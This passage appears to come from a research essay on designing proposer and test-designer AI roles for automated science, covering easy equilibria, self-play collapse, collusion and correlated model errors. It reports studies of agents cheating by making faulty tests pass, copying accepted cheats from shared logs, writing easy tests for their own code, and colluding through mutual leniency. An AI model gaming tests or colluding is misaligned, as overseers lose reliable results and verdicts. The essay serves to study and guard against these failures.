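A laboratory that uses the harsh test and can follow up only 20 drugs would find about ten that work. If it instead picked 20 at random from those that passed the fair test, it would find about three. The harsh test misses 90% of the working drugs, but the laboratory couldn't have followed up most of them anyway. It should still record the rejected drugs as effectively untested, because failing this test is very weak evidence about whether a drug works. This case for the harsh test doesn't apply to a laboratory with one important hypothesis, or to a proposer that needs to learn from its failures.

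Tests outside a hypothesis's range can also be valuable if a failure counts as a limit on the hypothesis rather than a refutation. Experiments on how carbon dioxide liquefies helped Johannes van der Waals develop a better gas equation in 1873, but engineers still use Boyle's law for low-density gases. A developer could reward the designer for finding such a limit without penalizing the proposer.

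## How training can settle into easy tests or empty agreement

Making the test designer gentler creates the opposite risk. The proposer and the designer can drift into an *easy equilibrium*, a stable state in which both earn good rewards but the tests no longer reveal much. This can happen without either planning it, as each adjusts to what the other is already doing.

### A game with two hypotheses and two tests

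Suppose the proposer can offer a bold hypothesis or a vague one. The bold one, that switching on VAV1 at least doubles IL-2 in stimulated T cells, has a 30% chance of being true. The vague one, that VAV1 influences how T cells respond to stimulation, has a 95% chance. The designer can choose a hard test (the fair test from earlier, with a power of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05) or an easy one (the trivial test, where both rates are 0.98).

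At first, the two roles share a bonus for validated discoveries. A hypothesis counts as validated if it passes its test and the judge, using the test's known error rates, then gives it at least a 50% chance of being true. The bonus is 15 points for a bold discovery and 3 for a vague one, and each hard test subtracts 1 point.

| Hypothesis | Test | Chance of passing | Belief after a pass | Average shared reward |
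|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | Hard | 30.5% | 0.885 | **3.6** |
| Bold | Easy | 98% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Vague | Hard | 86% | 0.997 | 1.6 |
| Vague | Easy | 98% | 0.95 | **2.9** |

The two equilibria of this game, shown in bold type, are a bold hypothesis with a hard test and a vague hypothesis with an easy test. In both, either role would lose by changing alone. In the second, a proposer that switched to a bold hypothesis would receive no reward, because the judge wouldn't accept a bold claim on such weak evidence, and a designer that switched to the hard test would cut the reward to 1.6.

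Learning can get stuck at either equilibrium because both are *strict*, meaning that each side has a single best reply to the other. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) proves for a broad family of learning algorithms that an equilibrium is stable and attracting if and only if it is strict.

The result of training depends on where the pair starts. If both roles began by choosing at random, gradual learning would lead them to the bold hypothesis and the hard test. But a proposer is probably worse early in training. If only 10% of its bold hypotheses are true, a bold hypothesis with a hard test earns 1.0 on average, so the proposer does better with vague hypotheses whichever test it faces. The designer then does better with easy tests.

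The proposer may later become able to produce bold hypotheses that are true 30% of the time, but by then it has no incentive to offer them. Bold hypotheses would increase the proposer's reward only if the designer chose the hard test more than 59% of the time, and the hard test would increase the designer's reward only if more than 28% of hypotheses were bold.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a cooperative game in which learners that keep exploring settle on an equilibrium worth 3 instead of the one worth 4, because a partner's mistakes lower the reward less there. More data or a larger network wouldn't change this. One remedy is leniency, where a learner ignores some of the low rewards that a partner's mistakes cause.

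Opposed rewards remove the equilibrium with easy tests but create another problem. Suppose the proposer earns a point for every pass and the designer earns a point for every failure. The designer then scores higher with the hard test, whichever hypothesis the proposer chooses. Against the hard test, the proposer scores higher with the vague hypothesis, which passes 86% of the time. The only equilibrium therefore pairs the hard test with the vague hypothesis, which is hardly worth testing.

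The developer could keep the larger bonus for bold discoveries and make the designer lose whatever the proposer gains. If hard tests carry no penalty, no pair of choices is stable. The designer's best reply to a bold hypothesis is the *easy* test, since passing it won't convince the judge. The proposer then turns vague, the designer returns to the hard test, and the proposer turns bold again. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) proves that in games of this size, two gradient learners may never settle, but their average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium. In this game's equilibrium, the proposer is bold only 7% of the time. If the designer also loses 1 point for each hard test, it always prefers the easy one, and the pair returns to vague hypotheses and easy tests.

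### Retreating to vague or safe hypotheses

A proposer can avoid failing a harsh designer's tests by offering a vague hypothesis, which fits almost any result, or a safe one, which may be precise but is something everybody already believes.

Agents sometimes retreat like this even without a hostile designer. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent run about a hundred experiments over ten weeks to improve an unusual image-recognition network. Whenever a prominent bold idea failed, the agent made only small proposals for several turns, until somebody prompted it to be bold again. Towards the end, it repeatedly wrote notes such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another small variation.

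Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame the agent's caution on the rule they had imposed, which kept a change only if it beat the best result so far. The agent never went back to a discarded design, so two changes that failed separately had no chance to succeed together. But the agent stayed cautious after failures even when the instructions allowed another bold attempt, so they attribute part of its caution to the model. They base this judgement on one run, without a controlled comparison.

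Agents can also drift towards easy *questions*. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good. They gave teams of six agents the research questions from published papers and withheld the findings. An author of one paper rated the 24 agent proposals that didn't overlap with its findings, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for pursuing minor details. The agents rediscovered 75.8% of that paper's findings when a supervisor agent held the others to their chosen direction for a fixed period and they received regular prompts to consider whether the work mattered. Without these two additions, they rediscovered 57.9%. Both additions rely on a model's judgement of what matters, though, and the agents still favoured easier questions.

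A developer could counter the retreat by rewarding risky predictions. Before the test, the proposer gives a probability for the result, and a party with no stake in the hypothesis supplies a reference forecast. The proposer then earns

reward = log₂(proposer's probability for the actual result ÷ reference probability for it)

With made-up numbers:

| Prediction | Reference | Proposer | True chance | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
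|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold: IL-2 at least doubles | 10% | 80% | 80% | +3.0 | −2.2 | **+2.0** |
| Bluff: the same, without good reason | 10% | 80% | 10% | +3.0 | −2.2 | −1.7 |
| Vague: T cells respond differently somehow | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe: stimulated T cells make IL-2 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9% | +0.01 | −3.3 | +0.01 |

The proposer receives a large reward only for predictions that are both bold and well founded. The reward is the difference between the proposer's logarithmic score and the reference forecast's, so the proposer still does best by reporting the probabilities it actually assigns. This reward also removes most of the incentive to choose tests with known results, because the reference forecast predicts those results too.

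However, a weak reference would make predictions based on ordinary knowledge look bold. The proposer could also earn points for predicting something irrelevant, such as a quirk of the measuring instrument, so somebody would have to check that each prediction follows from the hypothesis. None of these studies trained a proposer this way. *Pro² Agent* (2026), a system for AI research, takes a first step by requiring every hypothesis to include the size of the expected improvement. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest a cruder rule, also untested, that would require the agent to propose a hypothesis with an untried mechanism at set intervals. That would encourage novelty, but it wouldn't distinguish good bold ideas from unfounded ones.

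### Mediocre stable states

Researchers who trained programs by making them compete ran into the same problem in the 1990s. In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack described *mediocre stable states*, in which two competing populations stop improving well short of the best solution. Unlike disengagement, this can happen without either side winning all the time.

Blair and Pollack explain in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?* how players that learn by competing can settle into narrow or easy play. Suppose a game has two kinds of position, X and Y. A player that is good at X gains by steering the game towards X, and the more often the game goes there, the more the player benefits from specialising in X. An opponent can break this loop by learning to win at X, so that steering there no longer helps the first player. But if both players can steer, a larger loop may form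 in which each one's specialisation encourages the other's. They then keep playing the same narrow kind of game and never discover how weak they are elsewhere. Players can also settle into repeated draws, or take turns giving each other easy wins.

Backgammon seems to resist this. In earlier work, Pollack and Blair started with a neural network that knew nothing about the game and played it against slightly altered copies of itself. When a copy won enough games, they moved the network 5% of the way towards it. After 100,000 rounds, this simple method produced a network that won 40% of its games against a strong program trained on human experts' preferences.

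Blair and Pollack credit backgammon itself more than the method. The game has no draws, and the dice keep leading play into unfamiliar positions and make reversals common. While the two sides' pieces could still block each other, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%, so there was nearly always something to learn from the next move. But Blair and Pollack warn that adding randomness to another game won't necessarily help.

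A proposer and a test designer could form such a loop around one convenient line of T cells. The designer would keep using it because the results are clear, and the proposer would learn to predict how that line behaves and little else. Randomly drawing the donor, dose and measurement time from within the hypothesis's stated scope would be the closest equivalent to dice.

Using varied designers doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. A common way to keep a population varied is to share the reward for beating an opponent among everyone who beat it, which favours unusual skills. Cartlidge and Bullock found that this encourages the population to split into specialists, which together can form another mediocre stable state. Several designers, each good at attacking one kind of hypothesis, could leave the same gaps indefinitely.

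*Coevolutionary Statics* traces these states to a lack of objective information, since each side learns only how it did against the other. With computer programs, an interpreter can supply some of that information by running a program and reporting what it actually prints.

### "Survive or Collapse"

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, used this to study which safeguards keep self-play from collapsing. A single small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, played two roles. As proposer, it wrote a short Python program and an input. As solver, it predicted what the program would print. They varied three things:

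- **The solver's reward.** In the *grounded* version, an answer earned 1 if it matched the interpreter's output. In the *intrinsic* version, the solver answered 16 times and each answer earned the share of the 16 that agreed with it, whether or not they were right.
- **The proposer's reward.** This was always the solver's failure rate, but the answer key came either from the interpreter (grounded) or from the proposer's own claim about the output (intrinsic).
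- **The data gate.** With the gate on, a problem entered the training pool only if the program ran and printed the same thing twice. With it off, anything in a readable format could enter.

Pu and colleagues tried seven of the eight combinations. They repeated them on a second task, which used a tiny language of 15 operations whose interpreter always returns a single whole number. The final accuracies were:

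| Proposer's answer key | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| Interpreter | Truth | On | 71% | 61% |
| Interpreter | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Interpreter | Truth | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | Truth | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

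On the Python task, even a solver that never saw a correct answer improved greatly when trained with the gate. Every version trained without the gate ended up far worse than the untrained model and also became worse at two related tasks, including writing code.

The solvers rewarded for agreement fell into what Pu and colleagues call a *self-consistent attractor*. A solver that gives the right answer 60% of the time and scatters its other answers earns an average reward of about 0.40. If it gave the same wrong answer all 16 times, it would earn 1, and training would have nothing left to correct because every answer would earn the same reward. In the ungated Python runs, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy reached almost 1, the largest possible, within about 200 steps.

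The solvers rewarded for truth failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output could change from run to run, for example because Python may print the members of a set in a different order. Such programs have no fixed answer, so even a correct answer key couldn't grade the solvers reliably. These programs can't be written in the tiny language, where the solvers rewarded for truth stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate.

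Given that result, the paper's main claim, that no reward is sufficient without a gate, is a little too strong. A truthful reward prevented collapse when the environment guaranteed definite answers, though it didn't produce any clear improvement. More generally, the questions seem to need definite answers, which either a gate or the environment can ensure.

### Better proposers and small leaks

In the ungated Python runs with agreement rewards, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer's answer key came from the interpreter. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They explain that a better-informed proposer writes cleaner programs, so the solver's answers converge more quickly, and the solver is rewarded for agreement whether or not those answers are correct.

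I would treat this explanation as tentative. With the gate on, every program was clean and the same pair of rewards worked well, so clean programs can't cause the collapse by themselves. On the tiny language, the solver also finished at 38% with the informed proposer, compared with 18% with the uninformed one. The comparison seems to rest on one run of each version.

In the version where neither role had access to the truth, Pu and colleagues also let the gate admit a fixed share of the problems it should have rejected.

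| Share of bad problems admitted | Accuracy at predicting output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

The gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems widened long before the collapse. With a 5% leak, it rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the separate test barely changed. A broader average over several kinds of problem was even slower to show the damage. With a 40% leak, that average was still slightly above its starting value, although the model had lost the skill it was practising.

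Another run kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy later fell to 48%, compared with 69% for the strict gate. Oddly, the same leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start, which may mean that results vary a lot between runs. The exact thresholds are therefore less reliable than the order in which the warning signs appeared.

A strict gate doesn't guarantee continued progress either. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the problems already there. Loosening the gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside, which would also be a sensible way to disturb a mediocre stable state.

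### Without an interpreter

Science has no equivalent of the interpreter, because the mechanism an agent is looking for stays hidden throughout, as *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) points out.

If a developer rewards a proposer, a designer and a model judge for reaching the same verdict, all three can earn the full reward by accepting every hypothesis. Vague hypotheses make this easier because they leave less to disagree about. Ding and colleagues warn that even without training, a false measurement can pass through several rounds of fluent agreement until nobody can tell where it came from.

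The gate partly carries over to laboratory work. It checked only whether the program ran and gave the same output twice, not whether the solver was right. Similarly, a laboratory that doesn't know the true answer can admit a result to the training data only if the controls passed and an independent repeat agreed. This would be stricter than a feasibility gate that checks only the plan. However, laboratory measurements are noisy, so the gate would have to tolerate some variation and would always let some bad results through.

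The bigger difference is that a reproducible output correctly answers the question of what a program prints, but an experiment can be reproducible and still support a false hypothesis every time. The trivial VAV1 test, for example, would pass any repeatability check. A gate for science therefore also has to check whether the result would have been different if the hypothesis were false.

The early warning sign would be useful in a laboratory too. A developer can't measure the gap between agreement and truth on new hypotheses, but can estimate it by planting some hypotheses already known to be true and others known to be false. If the proposer and test designer agree more often as training continues while their accuracy on the planted hypotheses stays flat, the developer should stop training on their verdicts, even if the system's average scores still look good.

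## Collusion and shared blind spots between the two roles

If a proposer and a test designer agree more and more while their accuracy stays flat, the remedy depends on the cause. Easy tests may increase their combined reward. Each may be lenient with the other's work in return for the same treatment. Or they may make the same mistakes without cooperating.

### When cooperation pays

A shared reward leads to collusion if easy tests raise the total and training makes each role respond to that total. The rewards can look opposed and still have this property. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, train one language model to write programs and another to write tests for them. The program writer earns s, the share of tests its program passes. Half of the test writer's reward is for valid tests and half for tests the program fails. If every test is valid, the rewards at the start of training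 are

program writer: s

test writer: 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − s)

total: 1 + 0.5 × s

The total therefore rises from 1 to 1.5 as the tests get easier. A single model trained on the total would learn to write easy tests, while training two separate models, each on its own reward, does not reward either for raising the total. But if the training procedure compares each set of tests only with other sets of tests, as Code-A1's does, an easy test gets no credit for the program's success, and most of the incentive to write easy tests disappears even with one model.

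Trading favours requires repeated meetings. Suppose two agents take turns testing each other's hypotheses. A proposer earns 3 points for a pass and a tester earns 1 point for a failure. With the fair test used throughout, which 30.5% of hypotheses pass, each agent averages 1.61 points per round. If both pass everything, each earns 3. An agent that breaks the arrangement by testing fairly earns an extra 0.695 points at once, but loses 1.39 in every later round if its partner retaliates. Leniency is then worth keeping up if

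chance of another round ≥ 0.695 ÷ (0.695 + 1.39) = 1/3

Each agent also has to recognise its partner and find out how strictly that partner tested last time. A developer can prevent this by assigning testers at random and hiding who proposed what, or by using copies of the agents that have no memory of earlier rounds.

Zero-sum rewards remove both motives for collusion, because the agents can't raise their combined reward, and two agents that pass each other's work average zero reward, the same as two that test fairly.

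Shared errors can arise without reward, memory or intention, so zero-sum rewards don't prevent them. These rewards determine who gains from a disagreement but can't create one. Two models that predict the same wrong result have no disagreement to reward, just as the modules that bet against each other have nothing to bet on when they agree.

### One model writing both programs and tests

Programs and unit tests are the best-measured stand-ins for hypotheses and experiments. A unit test gives a program an input and compares the output with an expected answer. Researchers usually also have a trusted program or set of tests, so they can check whether a program that passed is correct.

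Models write tests that are easy for their own programs to pass, even without training that rewards doing so. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models' programs passed the models' own tests up to 40 percentage points more often than they passed the true tests. When the models supplied only the inputs and a correct program supplied the answers, the gap was at most 5 points. Most of the problem therefore seems to come from having the models supply the answers, though they may also choose inputs whose answers they can work out. The self-written tests still caught some errors.

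Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model in both roles with a system called CURE. If p is the probability that a test's expected answer is correct, a is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b is the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test, CURE rewards tests for increasing

p × (1 − a) − (1 − p) × b

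This equals power minus the false-positive rate because, in their model, a correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. Regret also rewards this difference.

The CURE paper also tested a simpler reward, given for any test that all the correct programs passed. With that reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the incorrect ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's reward. The same model wrote both the programs and the tests each time, so the simpler reward, rather than shared weights, made the tests easier here.

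### What separate weights changed

Code-A1 uses separate models so that the test writer can safely read the program it is attacking. Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that a single model in both roles would collude with itself by writing trivial tests if it could read the program. They didn't measure whether this happens, because the model in their single-model comparison had no access to the programs when it wrote tests.

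They did run a version with separate models in which the test writer was also kept from seeing the program. It allows a fairer comparison for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters:

| Version | Test writer sees the program | Accuracy of programs | Tests with correct answers | Deliberate bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model in both roles | No | 55.9% | 23.4% | 28.9% |
| Separate models | No | 55.0% | 23.8% | 23.5% |
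| Separate models | Yes | 57.0% | 27.1% | 26.4% |

Giving the test writer separate weights brought no clear benefit on its own. Letting it see the program improved all three results, but its tests still caught fewer deliberate bugs than the single model's. With the two larger models, the single model's tests again caught slightly more bugs, while the separate test writer's answers were more often correct. These differences are small, so they are weak evidence for either arrangement, but they don't support the idea that a model that fills both roles necessarily writes easier tests.

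The UTRL system also trains two models against each other. *RM -RF* (2026) reports that UTRL's 3-billion-parameter test writer outperformed GPT-4.1 at writing tests. This shows that adversarial training can produce a good test designer, but not that separate weights were the reason.

### How these systems filter invalid tests

A test writer rewarded for failures can earn that reward by giving a wrong expected answer. Code-A1 prevents this by running every test on a trusted program. It discards tests that crash or repeat another test, and replaces wrong expected answers with correct ones. Removing the validity half of the reward made training unstable, while rewarding only validity made the tests trivial.

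CURE needs no trusted program, but it uses trusted tests to label the model's programs as right or wrong. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, notes that a system can do without reference code and still depend on reference answers during training. UTRL depends on reference programs as well. In *ACE* (2026), one model alternates between the two roles, and as adversary it writes only inputs, so it can't supply a wrong answer. ACE also uses some trusted tests.

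Other systems rely more on agreement between programs and tests. *ZeroCoder* (2026) trains models to write both without trusted answers. Its programs improve, but the rule that picks out promising ones becomes less reliable as the models change. *BACE* (2026) uses a few public tests as anchors. If programs and tests agree with each other but the programs fail the anchors, the system lowers its confidence in both. Discarding any test that every program fails can remove wrong tests, but *CoSPlay* (2026) points out that it may also remove the only test that exposes a bug all the programs share.

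A laboratory could use settled findings as anchors, but these only reveal errors that affect settled cases. If both roles share a false belief about an unfamiliar gene, they could pass every anchor and still agree on the wrong conclusion.

### Training on a shared false belief

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, planted such an error by training a small model to misread "at most n" as "fewer than n". The model then wrote problems, each with a program whose output became the answer key, and trained on its own answers that matched the key. For a problem about how many numbers in a list are "at most 7", the key would therefore leave out the 7s.

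The programs all ran correctly, but they contained the misreading. In the first round of one run, all 431 checkable problems of this kind had the wrong answer key. After three rounds of training, the model answered test questions correctly at most 3% of the time. When a copy of the model without the planted error wrote the programs for the answer key, that figure rose to between 23% and 58% across four runs.

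This is good evidence that an outside model can correct an error that self-testing leaves in place, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers knew that the outside model didn't have the planted error. A developer choosing a second model for a laboratory wouldn't know whether it shared the first model's errors.

A correct answer key wasn't always enough to fix the model's errors either. Chauhan and colleagues had also taught the model to count from zero when asked for "the k-th smallest" number, and it almost never answered these problems correctly. The system trained only on problems that the model got right between one and seven times in eight attempts, so it filtered out nearly every problem that could have corrected the habit. In one six-round run, the habit barely changed.

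Correcting the "at most" error also produced a new one. When the limit itself wasn't in the list, the model increasingly counted the next number above it. By the third round, it did this in 18% to 38% of its answers to such questions. The training problems almost never covered this case. When the researchers asked for problems that did, the model with the planted error wrote none among 2,061 checkable problems, compared with 27% for the model without the error.

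Both models often changed the question instead, for example by adding that "the cap itself does not count". An outsider who follows that wording will give the same answer as a model that misreads "at most". The outsider therefore needs the original question as well as the proposer's version.

### Correlated errors among different models

Models from different companies share more blind spots than a developer might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody had publicly reported a direct link between them.

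*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, probably on different questions. Also, an event that nobody could have predicted makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. The gap is still large enough to be worrying.

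The earlier example of two reviewers who each overlook 30% of flaws covered only independent reviewers and exact copies. For correlations in between, the chance that both miss a flaw is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the chance that one reviewer misses it and r is the correlation. If r is 0.2, both miss 13% of flaws. If r is 0.77, both miss 25%, so the second reviewer adds very little. Correlations between forecasts may not carry over to reviews of experiments, so a developer should measure this directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure. Of all the pairings in which at least one model is wrong, it counts the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

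Models can also favour familiar work when they act as judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the answers' quality justified, and that Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from the same family. The effect was modest, around 0.02 in one comparison, and some models showed no bias or the reverse. A judge's preference for its own answers doesn't prove bias, since those answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes work that separates bias from real differences in quality using tasks with checkable answers. Using a judge from a different family than the proposer is an easy precaution, but the modest size of this bias suggests shared errors are the bigger problem.

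### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can also pick up faults from each other while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test had a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

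When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier programs, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some problems may make all agents more likely to cheat, which would exaggerate this difference. But when Vaid planted one accepted cheat in the record, cheating still rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

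An accepted cheat suggests to other agents that cheating is allowed and shows them a method that works. The apparent permission matters on its own, since 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when Vaid told them only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The method seems to matter too, because agents still copied cheats that had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated.

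The habit also carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

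Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in any of the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. This may not hold for other Claude models. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid's result shows how one agent's fault can spread to the others through shared information. It isn't collusion in the sense of raising a joint reward, because Vaid didn't train the agents or reward them for going along with each other. A test designer that reads a log of accepted experiments, including the trivial VAV1 test, might copy that test for the next gene. This is an extrapolation, because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems that no agent could honestly complete. But keeping unchecked tests out of the shared log would take little effort.

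Warnings worked best before the cheat had been accepted. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they got no warning, 12 did after a warning from one teammate, and 2 did after warnings from two. When the record showed the cheat as already accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

### The case for an informed test designer

The best argument against strict separation is that designing a good test takes subject knowledge, and the model that proposed the hypothesis may have the most. A separate test designer can be independent and still write poor tests because it lacks that knowledge.

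*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a system for fixing software bugs. One agent writes a test from the bug report, the system checks that the unrepaired program fails it, and another agent repairs the program without being able to change the test. The repair agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs without these tests, 57.3% with tests from another copy of the same model, and 65.3% with tests from the stronger GPT-5.6-sol. The roles were equally separate with both test writers, so the quality of the tests made the difference. After both agents were trained for their roles, the system fixed 72.6% of the bugs, compared with 68.3% for the trained repair agent without tests.

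Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared a familiar tester with an outsider. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small programs and its own tests, and the researchers checked how many of 46 deliberate faults different sets of tests caught:

| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught | Extra tokens per program |
|---|---|---|
| The builder, in the same conversation | 85.1% | none |
| The same model, in a fresh conversation | 95.4% | 126,000 |
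| GPT-5.5, in a fresh conversation | 85.1% | 70,000 |

The fresh conversation helped, but it also came with more work on the tests. The outside model did no better than the builder, and it caught no fault more often than the builder's model did in a fresh conversation. Sion and April point out that they tried only one outside model, so they can't tell whether its independence or its ability was responsible for this result.

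Their experiment was also unlikely to reveal an outsider's main advantage. The builder's programs were all correct, and the faults came from deliberate edits, so the builder and its copy had no misreading to share. The experiment by Chauhan and colleagues did have such a misreading, and only the outside answer key helped. An informed designer seems better at finding where a hypothesis might fail, while an outsider is more useful when the hypothesis and the test rest on the same false belief.

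Seeing the proposer's work can also either help or hurt the test designer. Code-A1's test writer did better when it could read the program. But in *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), five untrained models caught 25% of faults when they wrote tests from the task description alone, and only about 14% when the faulty program had already appeared in the same conversation. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the disadvantage. Code-A1 tells its test writer that the program has bugs and corrects the test writer's expected answers. The five models had neither form of help, and probably took the program's behaviour as a guide to what was right.

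A developer could therefore split test design between two models. One would know the hypothesis in detail and choose the experiment. The other would see only the protocol and state what result to expect if the hypothesis were false. For the trivial VAV1 test, the second model should predict a rise in IL-2 whether or not the hypothesis is true. None of these studies has tried this division.

### What each kind of separation removes and costs

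| What is separate | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, in fresh conversations | The influence of the proposer's earlier reasoning | The same knowledge and habits | More computing, such as the 126,000 tokens in Sion and April's study |
| Weights | Training in one role changing behaviour in the other | Errors both models learned before they were separated | Training and running two models |
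| Developers | Some shared errors and most preference for the judge's own family | Errors from common training data | The outsider may be less capable |
| Information | Copying mistakes, or choosing a test for its known result | Errors both roles already hold | Tests aimed less precisely at weak points |
| Rewards | The gain from easy tests | All shared errors | A motive to set unfair tests |

These separations can't be ranked on a single scale, because collusion and shared errors have different causes. Models from two companies could still collude if they receive a joint bonus. Two copies of one model could share every error even if their rewards are opposed, and so could AutoCog's advocates, which all ran on one model.

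A developer with limited resources should probably start with fresh conversations and restricted information, because these take few resources and have the best measured benefits. Separate rewards become important once training rewards hypotheses that pass. An outside model is most useful for questions where the proposer's beliefs might be wrong, and it has to be competent. Sion and April add that the builder shouldn't be able to start, configure or stop the verifier.

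Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, go further and propose using agents that different organisations own and manage. The agents would work on a common dataset and post their models, settings, intermediate results and replication attempts on a shared "blackboard". If one agent reproduced another's result under the same conditions, both would earn a reward. This would encourage agents to document their work and repeat each other's, which current scientific careers rarely reward.

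The submitter and the reproducer would also both be rewarded for reporting success. Oyama and colleagues recognise that the two could collude, or that agents could submit fabricated results in bulk. They report no experiments, so it isn't known how often this would happen. Assigning reproducers at random would make collusion harder. Among 20 agents, a submitter with one secret partner would draw that partner only 1 time in 19. Paying reproducers the same whether or not the replication succeeds would remove their reason to report a false success, though somebody would still have to check that they had done the work.

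Even honest reproducers could confirm a false hypothesis, because a trivial test like the VAV1 one gives the same result each time it is run. The blackboard could also spread a bad method between organisations, the way cheats spread through Vaid's teams. It would be safer to post only the hypothesis at first and reveal the submitter's experiment after the reproducer has committed to its own test.
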